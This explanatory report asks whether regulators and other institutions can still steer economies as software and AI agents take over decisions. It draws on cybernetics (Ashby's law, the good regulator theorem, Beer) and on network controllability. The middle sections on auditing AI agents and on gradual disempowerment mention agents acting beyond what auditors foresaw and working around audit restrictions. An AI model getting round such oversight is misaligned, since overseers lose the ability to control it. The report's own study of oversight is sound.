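# Can human institutions keep steering increasingly automated economies and societies?

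## What steering a social system involves

Steering a social system means directing a market, a public service or a flow of information toward goals that people have chosen, and redirecting it when they choose new ones. In modern states, this work falls largely to oversight bodies (regulators, courts, auditors and parliaments). These institutions developed around decisions that people made at human speed. Software now makes many of those decisions, faster and in greater numbers than any official can follow, and scholars disagree about whether oversight bodies can still direct the result.

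US securities markets illustrate how activity can grow faster than regulators can build the means to monitor it. In May 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, proposed a single record of orders and trades across all exchanges, because assembling one from scattered sources was slow and prone to error. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the proposal. Meanwhile, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), options quotes on the median day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, or roughly ten million a second while the market is open. The system took in 154 trillion records in 2024, while the 2016 plan had allowed for 14.6 trillion a year. In August 2026 the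 SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that the agency would rescind the 2012 rule as part of an overhaul (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

### The control loop

A thermostat is a textbook example of steering. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the temperature somebody chose, and switches the heater on or leaves it off. Then it measures again, and the new reading reflects both any heat the heater added and any draught from the window. This repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening is called a control loop. The draught is a disturbance, an event that pushes a system away from the desired outcome unless something counteracts it.

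Germany's regulation of petrol prices is an example of steering by a regulator. Filling stations must report every price change in real time to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority, so that drivers can compare prices online. This reporting is the sensing step. In March 2026, petrol was up by almost 28 cents a litre since the end of February and diesel by 51 cents, in the wake of the Iran conflict, according to tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026). The government responded by adopting an Austrian model. Since 1 April, German stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Rengier and Preetz's *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is €100,000 and that prosecution falls to authorities in the sixteen federal states, which had not yet been designated.

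*Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), a second analysis, from the research institutes ZEW and DICE, compared prices at about 15,000 stations with wholesale prices over a 28-day window around the start of the rule. DICE reported that margins on petrol had risen by about six cents a litre on average. Stations charged more from noon into the evening, and drivers lost the many small price dips they used to catch during the day. The federal government, answering a question in the Bundestag, said that the gap between pump and wholesale prices jumped on 1 April, peaked again on 8 April and then fell back to about its late-March level. The window is too short to distinguish a lasting rise from a temporary one, but neither account shows that the rule lowered margins.

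This loop was fast by the standards of legislation. Its response lag, the time from the start of a harm to an intervention that changes it, was about five weeks at best, if the rule changed the harm at all. The decision was the weak step because it relied on a guess about how thousands of sellers would react, and the Austrian evidence for that guess was already inconclusive.

### What it means to be in control

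Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on loss of control rarely explain what control is. They define it as being able to choose goals that one can plausibly reach and that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway. Buying a lottery ticket does not give someone control over the lottery either, because a win is possible but not reliable. But a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes, even without directing each sheep.

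Steering a social system has four requirements. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace those that fail or no longer serve a purpose. Second, there must be a working control loop. Third, the system needs enough variety, meaning a wide enough range of responses to handle the disturbances it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Fourth, if the system contains people or units with their own goals, those goals must not work against the larger one. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and pays bonuses so that drivers who pursue their own interests also deliver on time. This last requirement can conflict with the need for variety, because rules that keep drivers working toward the company's goal also limit what they can do when a road closes.

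Chin and colleagues' definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so a regulator could regain control simply by aiming for less. To address this weakness, they assess control one goal at a time and always specify who has it and at what level. For example, a finance ministry may have firm control over its budget but none over house prices.

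The social theorists Watson and Brezovec raise a more radical objection. They argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and they recommend "attunement" to its own logic instead. Chin and colleagues answer that attunement amounts to observing a system and shaping its conditions, which already counts as control in their sense. This settles the disagreement over the word "control", but Watson and Brezovec's practical warning about trying to command a social system still applies, as the German noon rule suggests.

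### Seeing, stopping, redirecting and revising

An institution's steering capacity is its ability to notice where a system is heading, choose where it should go, change its course in time, and revise that choice later. An institution can have one of these abilities without the others.

The SEC's audit trail lets regulators see market activity, but even this view is partial. Since January 2026 the audit trail no longer has to collect customers' identities, so regulators who want a name must request it from the broker. Stopping means halting all or part of a system, as when an exchange suspends trading in a share. It takes little understanding of what went wrong, but it does not change the system's direction once trading resumes. Redirecting is harder because the system keeps running and its members respond to the intervention, but it sometimes works on a very large scale. After scientists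 detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been gradually recovering. Chin and colleagues count this as a functioning control loop for humanity.

Revising the goal means deciding that the original goal was wrong, and it is the ability that technical accounts of oversight most often leave out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as monitoring it and intervening to reduce its risks, which requires knowing when to intervene and having the power to do so. This definition covers seeing, stopping and much of redirecting, but only for a task that somebody has already chosen. Choosing the task is political, and Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, doubt that parliaments can do their part of it on the old timetable, because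 a parliament that examines the oversight of algorithms once a session is reviewing "a historical record". They want continuous scrutiny. Chin and colleagues, by contrast, think slowness may be a virtue when humanity sets its largest goals, since it leaves time to check whether a new goal does any good. The two positions are compatible if scrutiny is quick and goals change slowly, but few institutions work that way now.

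### One model, many firms, no single controller

Gaube and colleagues describe how a hospital can arrange oversight in layers for a single AI system whose only task is to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects a faulty report before it reaches the patient, developers watch for errors that build up over many scans, and a compliance officer enforces the rules.

A market can still go wrong when every firm in it has such layers, because systems that each behave as designed can together destabilise it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) draws this lesson from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading strategies interacted under stress. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) extends the point to AI agents, which can each stay within a mandate and still interact to produce an outcome that nobody planned. According to the same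 survey, having a person approve each decision is not a solution, because it would remove the efficiency that makes the agents worth using.

An overseer can also change the rules under which trading programs interact. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) compares two ways of running an exchange. A continuous order book ranks orders by price and then by arrival time, so a millisecond's lead is worth money and traders race for it. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous, which shifts competition from speed towards price. A regulator that required batch auctions would change the incentives of every trading program without inspecting any of them. So a regulator can lose control of a market even when each firm fully controls its own models. It might also be able to steer the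 market while knowing only a little about those models.

Humanity as a whole has no regulator. It has "no defined locus of authority", in the words of Chin and colleagues, and no explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from what billions of people argue about, buy, copy and abandon. Governments can build a control loop for a single problem, as they did for the ozone layer, and they can agree on common aims, as they did in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but neither put anyone in charge of humanity as a whole. Even steering the price of petrol in Germany involved a federal office, a national law and sixteen states.

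This dispersal has frustrated people but also protected them, because institutions that fail for unrelated reasons seldom all fail together. Chin and colleagues worry that AI is weakening this protection. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market through which businesses connect their software to large language models, so decisions in many unconnected firms may come to share blind spots. They also expect that if people lose control at this scale, it will be through many small, locally sensible acts of delegation, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

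### How far automation has gone

The available figures measure different things, and most count decisions without measuring how much discretion the software had. The SEC says the "vast majority" of US securities transactions are electronic, a category that includes trades a person places by clicking a button. A narrower but older figure comes from CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's summary of research by ESMA, the EU markets supervisor. High-frequency trading made up 24% to 43% of the value traded in a sample of 100 European stocks in May 2013, depending on the method. ESMA now cites the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading as a reason to advise national authorities on it. Nearly half of the capital-markets firms in a recent survey have generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy, Lyudvig (2026) reported in November in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy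 Remains Limited*.

Pricing has sped up even in ordinary businesses. German filling stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and eighteen times a day in early 2024, according to the Bundeskartellamt. That pace suggests the stations use pricing software, although the office counted only the price changes, not the programs behind them.

Online platforms supply the best numbers, because EU law requires them to report each decision to remove or restrict content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion such decisions for a 180-day period ending around September 2026. Platforms had fully automated 43% of them, or about nine million a day. Over two years, users lodged 165 million appeals with the platforms, and 30% succeeded, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). Because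 people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, 30% is not the overall error rate. The database covers moderation but not the ranking of feeds, which on X, for example, is done by a neural network.

The evidence on official decisions and software work comes more from individual cases than from totals. Engin and colleagues describe algorithms that determine who is eligible for public services, and Chin and colleagues point to a system in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. In software, Amazon required most of its engineers to use its own coding agent. A series of storefront failures followed in March 2026. Internal documents linked them to AI-assisted changes, but the company publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

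Many businesses use AI, but most still use it only lightly. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 businesses found that 70% of euro-area firms used AI in the last four months of 2025 and 7% used it intensively.

### Where the five views part

There are five main views on whether oversight bodies can keep steering under these conditions. The first, based on cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, is that an overseer with too few distinct responses cannot keep outcomes within a narrow range. The second, based on the mathematics of networks, is that independent inputs at a few well-chosen points, called driver nodes, can be enough to steer the whole network. The third, known as gradual disempowerment, is that institutions have served people largely because they needed their work, and will stop serving them as AI takes over that work. Fourth,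 advocates of polycentric governance expect many overlapping and partly independent authorities to manage what no single authority could. The fifth view is that AI spreads through economies slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Ashby's law and the network result differ on how much of a system's complexity an overseer has to match. Gradual disempowerment raises a different problem, since an oversight body with every tool it needs may lose its reasons to use them on people's behalf. The success of polycentric governance depends on whether many authorities cover one another's gaps or merely create more places where nobody is responsible. There is also disagreement about whether institutions can adapt quickly enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI capabilities that improve from month to month with major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and implement.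 Those who expect institutions to adapt reply that the pace of use matters more than the pace of invention, and the 7% figure supports them for now.

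## The view that overseers must match the complexity of what they oversee

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of different outcomes an overseer must accept, given how many distinct disturbances it faces and how many distinct responses it has. A regulator that can only fine a firm or leave it alone, for example, has two responses, however many ways the firm finds to do harm. People who apply the law to automated economies conclude that human overseers will lose control unless they gain responses or simplify what they oversee. The arithmetic is sound, and most of the disagreement is about what to count when the system is a stock market and the overseer is a government agency.

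### The regulation game

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game between two players. The disturbance, D, picks a row of a table. The regulator, R, sees that row and then picks a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet. In the book's first game, R's goal is the outcome *a*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
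| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and gets *a* every time. R could also hold the outcome at *b* or *c*, so R has complete control. The table represents everything the overseer must take as given, such as how traders react when an exchange suspends a share.

R is worse off in another of Ashby's tables, which has five disturbances and four responses. R can always get *a* or *d*, but cannot get *b* against two of the disturbances, and can never get *c* because no cell contains it. An overseer with many responses may therefore still lack the one needed for a particular outcome.

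To reach a general result, Ashby restricts the game to tables in which no response gives two disturbances the same outcome. Each outcome then appears at most once in each response's column, so in a table with c columns it can result from at most c disturbances. Covering r disturbances therefore requires at least r/c different outcomes.

Suppose a market supervisor faces 1,000 kinds of disturbance and has 20 responses, ranging from a telephone call to a trading halt. If every disturbance eventually occurs, there will be at least 1,000/20 = 50 different outcomes, however well the supervisor matches responses to disturbances. A supervisor with only one response would get 1,000 outcomes, one for each disturbance, and would have no influence over which occurred. Keeping the number down to 50 requires each response to have the right effect on each disturbance it is used against. In a real market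 some responses may not, and the supervisor would then get more than 50 outcomes.

### Bits, entropy and the correction channel

Ashby prefers to measure variety in logarithms, because division then becomes subtraction. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. Writing V(D), V(R) and V(O) for the variety of disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, the law is

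V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

For the market supervisor, just under 10 bits of disturbance less 4.3 bits of response leave about 5.6 bits, which is 50 outcomes again.

Counting disturbances gives a daily nuisance the same weight as a once-a-century crash. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into information theory, takes account of how often each event happens. It measures the average uncertainty, in bits, about which event will come next. If one of the 1,000 disturbances accounted for half of all cases and the other 999 were equally common, the entropy would be about 6 bits, compared with about 10 if all 1,000 were equally likely. The supervisor's work would be easier on average, but the crash could still be among the 999 rarer disturbances.

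The entropy version of the law takes three steps. Write H(E) for the entropy of the outcomes and H(E|R) for what remains of it once the response is known. Knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). The no-repeats condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that for any fixed response the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances. And by the ordinary rules of entropy, H(D|R) equals H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). Together these give

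H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The middle term, H(R|D), measures the variation in the overseer's responses that the disturbance doesn't explain. A supervisor who chose among the 20 responses by rolling a twenty-sided die would have a large H(R) and an equally large H(R|D), and the two would cancel. So variety helps only when the responses depend on the disturbance. The minimum is lowest when the disturbance fully determines the response, in which case it equals H(D) − H(R).

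Shannon had already proved a similar result about telephone and telegraph lines. If noise corrupts a message, an engineer can add a second line to carry corrections, but the amount of noise this correction channel can remove is limited to the amount of information it carries. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, sets out to show how the two theorems are related. Noise corresponds to disturbance, and the correction channel to the regulator. The message corresponds to constancy, such as the steady room temperature that a thermostat maintains.

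This view shifts attention from an overseer's legal powers to the channel that supplies its information. An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* imagines a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each capable of a million bits of manoeuvre a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, far less than the divisions' ten million. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so his orders would fall short even if his intelligence were perfect. Complete regulation is therefore impossible, although no general would want to control every enemy platoon.

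### How much a looser goal saves

Few regulators insist on one exact outcome either. A financial supervisor wants to prevent a crash but accepts any of many orderly prices. If the number of acceptable outcomes is *a*, the supervisor needs only *r/a* responses, rather than one for each of the *r* disturbances.

The system may also absorb some disturbances by itself. A bank with plenty of capital survives losses of many kinds, and the supervisor can treat them all alike. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column, which cuts the minimum number of outcomes to r/(k × c). With both kinds of relief, the overseer needs at least r/(k × a) responses. For 1,000 disturbances, the numbers fall quickly:

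| Acceptable outcomes | Responses needed if each disturbance gives a different outcome | Responses needed if each response can give ten disturbances the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 |
| 500 | 2 | 1 |

The popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is not true in general. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by the cyberneticists Heylighen and Joslyn, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet usually finds food and escapes poison in a complicated environment. Advocates of simple rules for banks make a related argument.

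Buffers and loose goals reduce the number of responses an institution needs, but they also limit what it can do. Ashby contrasts the tortoise, whose shell blunts many different blows, with the unarmoured fencer, who has to parry each thrust. The shell needs no information and works at any speed, but it does only one job, while the fencer's skill can serve other purposes. Ashby also shows that choosing a goal depends on full regulation, because if a regulator can hold any outcome against any disturbance, whoever sets its target controls the result. An institution that relies on buffers and loose goals may keep a system safe, but it will have much less power to take the system somewhere new when the public changes its mind, and that power is part of steering capacity.

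### Whether a good regulator must be a model

An overseer also has to match its responses to the right disturbances, which seems to require some understanding of the system. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove this requirement in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their good regulator theorem is one of the best-known results in cybernetics, but readers often think it proves more than it does.

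In the theorem, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and the best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest such regulator follows a fixed mapping from each state of the system to one response. If a regulator sometimes gave two responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction made the two outcomes more unequal in frequency. The best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so the simplest version needs only one of them.

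This is a weak sense of "model". A mapping can assign the same response to every state, so where one response always works best, a regulator that contains no information about the system satisfies the theorem. "Best" is weak too, because a regulator that produces the same disastrous outcome every time reduces the entropy of outcomes to zero. The theorem establishes only a mapping, although the paper's summary calls the regulator "isomorphic" with the system, which suggests a one-to-one correspondence. Conant and Ashby admit that some equally good regulators are not models but are needlessly complicated. They also remark that "model" has so many definitions that almost any claim of this kind could be made true.

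Chin and colleagues nevertheless read the theorem as requiring a decision-maker to have a good model of its environment, including its social structure and its behaviour over time. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report on what the records of AI agents can prove, Janssen (2026) is more careful and applies the theorem only to overseers that sense, decide and can affect what happens next. This excludes an auditor who only reviews past events.

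A better reason for an institution to understand what it oversees is that its goals may change. In Ashby's first table, a regulator could hold the outcome at *a* by following a memorised list: β for 1, α for 2, γ for 3. If the goal changed to *b*, every entry would be wrong. Somebody who knew the whole table could work out the new list (α, γ, β) at once, while somebody who knew only the old list would have to find the new one by trial and error. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a fixed measure of success.

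Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that respond to causes from those that respond to errors. A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat after the blood cools, but the skin usually senses cold air early enough to prevent the drop. A regulator that waits for errors can never remove them entirely. Much public regulation waits for errors, as Germany's did when petrol prices rose for weeks before the noon rule took effect. Ashby's game assumes that the regulator has finished responding before the outcome starts to take shape. A person watching a program that trades in milliseconds can respond that early only by setting limits in advance.

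### Attenuation and amplification

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, turned Ashby's inequality into advice for organisations. A manager with too little variety can reduce the variety of what reaches them, which Beer called attenuation, or increase the variety of their responses, which he called amplification. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in large companies, summarises his Viable System Model as nested layers that do both. Each operating unit contains a small version of the whole regulatory structure, so it can handle most problems without passing them to a higher layer.

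Attenuation makes it possible to oversee anything large. When AI made it easy to mass-produce weak survey papers, the open-access archive arXiv stopped considering computer-science surveys and position papers until a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. Chin and colleagues mention this as a response to receiving more submissions than the moderators could handle. In Beer's terms, arXiv attenuated its input by relying on journal and conference reviewers to filter it.

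A filter can also remove what the overseer most needs to see. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that reviews its routes using data from its timetable app and cuts the ones that look empty. Elderly passengers, who seldom use the app, lose their buses, and nothing in the data shows it. Beer guarded against this with a separate alarm line, the algedonic channel (from the Greek for pain and pleasure), which carries urgent signals past every layer of management to someone with the authority to act. It works for problems that someone in the organisation notices, so the passengers missing from the data would need a way to reach it.

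When an overseer amplifies its variety through other people, the added variety is harder to credit to the overseer. Ashby argued that under his law of requisite variety, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although his control was commonly called total. Ministers and officials added many responses, but only by using their own judgement, and to that extent the responses were theirs. A regulator faces a milder form of the same problem when it hires inspectors or requires firms to police themselves. It gains variety but then has to keep those people working towards its goal.

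In Telukunta and colleagues' formula for amplification, human variety multiplied by an engineered gain must at least equal the agents' peak behavioural variety. The gain comes from tools and procedures that let one person's decision settle many cases. Whether software can provide it safely is a separate problem. The required gain depends on how variety is measured. A supervisor with 20 responses who faces 1,000 disturbances needs a gain of 50 if variety is a count, but only about 2.3 if it is in bits. Telukunta and colleagues also describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox", in which the better a company gets at launching agents automatically, the faster the interactions among those agents exceed what their human supervisors can handle.

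### Responses of the right size

Ashby's count leaves out the size of a disturbance. A thousand small frauds and a run on the banking system need different kinds of response, and an agency that copes well with the frauds may be unable to handle the run. To account for size, the complexity scientists Yaneer Bar-Yam and Alexander Siegenfeld have developed a multi-scale version of the law, in which an overseer needs enough variety at every scale where disturbances occur. A surplus at one scale does not make up for a shortage at another.

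An agency with twelve inspectors, each making one yes-or-no decision, shows why matching complexity is demanding. If the inspectors work independently, the agency has 12 bits of variety, but no action is larger than one inspector can take alone. If all twelve always act together, the agency can act at twelve times that scale but has only 1 bit of variety. If they work in four teams of three, it has 4 bits at three times the scale. In each case, the bits multiplied by the size of the action equal twelve. An agency with a fixed staff must therefore give up some of its ability to handle separate cases to take larger coordinated action. A central bank can move a whole economy by changing its interest rate, but it cannot fix one lender's faulty credit model that way. A thousand case officers could fix such models one at a time but could not stop a bank run that takes an afternoon. Those who favour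 many overlapping authorities hope to combine large coordinated action with the ability to handle many separate cases.

The multi-scale law also explains how shared AI models can make a market harder to oversee while reducing its total variety. If hundreds of firms replace their own staff's varied judgement with the same few models, mistakes that used to be small and unrelated can happen together. Variety then moves from the small scale to the large one, where most regulators have few responses. Counting only total variety would hide this shift and make the market look easier to oversee. Chin and colleagues see this danger in the concentration of the AI market.

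### Auditing agents that keep changing

The most direct application of Ashby's law to AI concerns audits. Many organisations examine an AI system before launch or at fixed intervals and rely on the result until the next examination. That suits software whose behaviour the designers can list in advance. But AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks of many steps, choose their path as they go and can later act in ways an auditor could not foresee. Janssen argues from Ashby's law that a one-off audit, if it is the only form of oversight, is the wrong class of regulator for such agents, because it acts once while they keep generating new behaviour.

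In entropy terms, a pass-or-fail verdict has at most 1 bit of variety. The auditor delivers it before the disturbances arrive, so it carries no information about which of them will occur and, under Ashby's condition, cannot reduce the uncertainty of the outcomes. A second audit a year later would respond only to the previous year's behaviour.

Janssen calls this an application of the law, not an information-theoretic proof. The difference matters because the bound depends on how many disturbances each response can neutralise, and an auditor may have the power to change that number. Suppose the auditor lets an agent go live only without access to the company's bank account. That one restriction prevents thousands of different plans from ending in a payment, including plans nobody has thought of. Switching an exchange to batch auctions has a similar effect on every strategy that depends on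 speed. The argument therefore counts against audits that only inspect. An audit that leads to a redesign can keep working until the agents find a way around it, so somebody has to keep watching for that.

Oversight requires records that people can interpret. Janssen gives the example of a bank with two AI agents, one permitted to read confidential documents about a pending deal and the other to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read a file, that the second sent a message, and that both had permission. It would be an offence for information from the file to pass into the message, but the log doesn't show whether that happened. To settle the matter, a record has to show what legal category the data belonged to and whether the message derived from it. Longer logs of the same kind would not help, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes to gain variety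 by collecting more data. Janssen's evidence so far consists of constructed cases. An experiment that will give three panels of experts different kinds of record has a protocol but no published results.

Even an overseer that knows what is happening may not use the powers it has. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it is able to do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard will fail in one if its owner has capped its output to save fuel. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had the intrinsic variety to respond, because it had the jets, but no effective variety, so it had to call on France and Italy.

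Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, and the mathematics supports them. In the entropy version, H(R) depends on which responses the regulator actually makes and how often. An agency with 20 statutory powers that answers every violation with a warning letter has an H(R) of zero, and the outcomes are the same as if it had only one power. Budgets, fear of litigation and political pressure can keep powers unused. A larger enforcement budget might help such an agency, but new legislation would not.

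AI can increase effective variety while reducing intrinsic variety. The payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and, by the company's account, did the work of 700 agents. Klarna slowed its hiring and let its workforce shrink. It handled routine queries faster, but its service on unusual cases got much worse, and it began recruiting again. Chin and colleagues conclude that Klarna may have gained effective variety at first and lost intrinsic variety as its staff left. Such a loss is easy to notice in customer service because customers complain.

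The disturbances are multiplying as well. Chin and colleagues point to courts, where AI has made false evidence easy to produce while checking it still takes a lot of work. They also note that an organisation able to answer any one information request may still fail to answer a thousand on time. The volume is itself a disturbance, even when each request is ordinary, and a rival or a campaigner with an AI agent can now create it in an afternoon.

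### Whether anybody can measure variety

Ashby wrote that his law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a theorem about how letters can fill a rectangular table, so no new machine could refute it. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, regards this as a weakness and calls the law a limited tautology. He warns that designers who mistake it for a general truth about the world may overlook other ways to build a controller. Ashby's own extension allows for two such ways, buffers and looser goals, so the criticism applies more to the slogan that overseers must match the complexity of what they oversee than to the theorem. The theorem is useful for a real market only if someone can fill in the table.

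Nobody seems to have published a count of the variety of an actual market or regulator, and it is not obvious what such a count would include. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, points out that variety depends on which variables an observer chooses. An engineer who controls a lake's water level and a biologist who looks after its fish will give different numbers for the same lake. He considers the figure incalculable for a large business with thousands of variables.

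In one of Berrisford's examples, a nation's variety depends on what its government needs to distinguish. He classifies each citizen as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, which makes four possible states, or 2 bits. A nation of a million such citizens has two million bits of variety if the government cares about each person, but less than 60 bits if it cares only about how many people are in each of the four groups. A tax office needs the individual details, while a finance ministry might manage with the group totals, so the same country can be far too complex for one part of its government and manageable for another.

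The law of requisite variety concerns distinct kinds of disturbance, so counting events doesn't measure what regulators have to deal with. US options quotes have multiplied since 2017, but most are routine updates. The variety regulators face may have grown far less than the number of quotes, or it may have grown more if faster programs can interact in ways that slower ones could not.

Telukunta and colleagues are the most ambitious about measurement. They describe earlier applications of Ashby's law to AI governance as qualitative, and want certifiers to test the inequality they propose, using documents such as a "variety budget" for each deployment. But their three empirical studies classify failures, tools and deployments instead of counting states. They found, for example, that 82% of documented agent failures in production involved more than one of the framework's four layers. This is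 evidence that agents fail in complicated ways, but it does not show how much variety the supervisors lacked or whether more would have prevented the failures.

Without numbers, advice about how much variety to aim for rests on judgement, and sources disagree. Principia Cybernetica Web recommends that a system always try to maximise its internal variety, because the disturbances it might face are unlimited. Berrisford prefers a lean controller that gathers only what it needs, because unused data is expensive and tends to be of poor quality. Berrisford's position is more realistic for a public regulator, provided it can expand quickly when a new kind of disturbance appears.

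Berrisford's other objection would remain even if somebody solved the measurement problem. In Ashby's game, one regulator acts alone, but share prices respond to central banks, foreign governments, tax law and rumour all at once. A supervisor with ample variety can still fail because other people are influencing the same variables. The game also requires the overseer to answer each disturbance separately, whereas the parts of a real market are connected, and pressure on one large bank can change the behaviour of fifty others that the supervisor never contacts. How much an overseer can achieve may therefore depend on where it intervenes as well as on how many responses it has.

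## The view that control of a few key points is enough

Influence spreads from firm to firm, so a regulator may be able to steer companies it never contacts. When a central bank raises the rate at which it lends to commercial banks, households that have never dealt with it pay more for their mortgages. Physicists and engineers have studied how few points in a network someone must act on to steer all of it. Their best-known theorem, from 2011, gives an exact number for any network whose links are known. Proposals to govern AI through advanced chips or the leading laboratories rest on a similar hope, usually without the mathematics. The theorem is correct, but the number depends on how each member of the network behaves when the others aren't influencing it. Under one assumption about that behavior, someone would have to act separately on four in five companies in an ownership network, while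 under another a single input could steer any network.

### When a network is controllable

In control theory, the branch of engineering used to keep aircraft and robots on course, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. For a group of banks, the state might be the amount each one is lending. This standard is demanding because "any state" includes combinations that no regulator would want, such as every second bank doubling its loans while the rest stop lending.

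The usual starting point is a linear model, in which twice the push has twice the effect:

dx(t)/dt = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) lists the states of the network's N members, or nodes, at time t, and the left-hand side is their rate of change. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the strength of node j's influence on node i, or zero if there is no link. The inputs are in u(t), and B shows which nodes receive them.

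The engineer Rudolf Kalman published a test for such systems in 1963. A system is controllable if and only if

rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B] = N

B contains the directions in which the inputs push the system immediately. AB contains the directions in which they push it after their effect has travelled along one link, A²B after two links, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions among them. If the rank is less than N, the controller cannot reach some combinations of states.

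*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016), a review of the field, illustrates the test with a hub that influences two followers. If a regulator can act only on the hub, B represents the regulator's direct effect on the hub, AB represents the resulting effect on both followers in a fixed proportion, and A²B is zero because the followers influence nobody. The matrix [B, AB, A²B] therefore has rank 2, while full control needs rank 3. The regulator cannot move one follower without also moving the other.

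Kalman's test requires knowing the strength of every link, which is rarely possible for a real market. In 1974 C.-T. Lin showed that knowing which links exist is nearly enough. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of link strengths passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all do, and the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences.

Lin proved that only two things can prevent structural control. One is an unreachable node, which has no path to it from any input. The other is a dilation, a group of nodes with fewer sources of influence than members. Liu and Barabási summarize this as having more "subordinates" than "superiors". The two followers form a dilation because the hub is their only source.

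### Counting the driver nodes

A driver node is one that must receive its own independent input for the whole network to be controllable. Finding the smallest set of drivers by trial and error is impractical, since a network of 100 banks has more than 10³⁰ possible sets. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, found a faster method using matching, an idea from graph theory.

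A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node can therefore pass control to at most one other node and receive it from at most one. A maximum matching contains as many links as possible. Any node that no matching link points to needs an input of its own. This gives the minimum input theorem:

N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

N_D is the number of driver nodes and |M*| is the number of links in a maximum matching. The 1 is there for networks such as a ring, where every node is controlled by a neighbour but at least one still needs an input from outside. A standard algorithm finds a maximum matching quickly even in networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

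In a chain of ten nodes, each influencing the next, no two of the nine links share a start or an end. All nine therefore belong to the matching, and 10 − 9 leaves one driver, the node at the top. When one hub has nine followers, all nine links start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them. That leaves 10 − 1 = 9 drivers, which are the hub and any eight of its followers. The hub moves all its followers together, so a regulator who wants them to behave differently from one another must contact eight of them directly.

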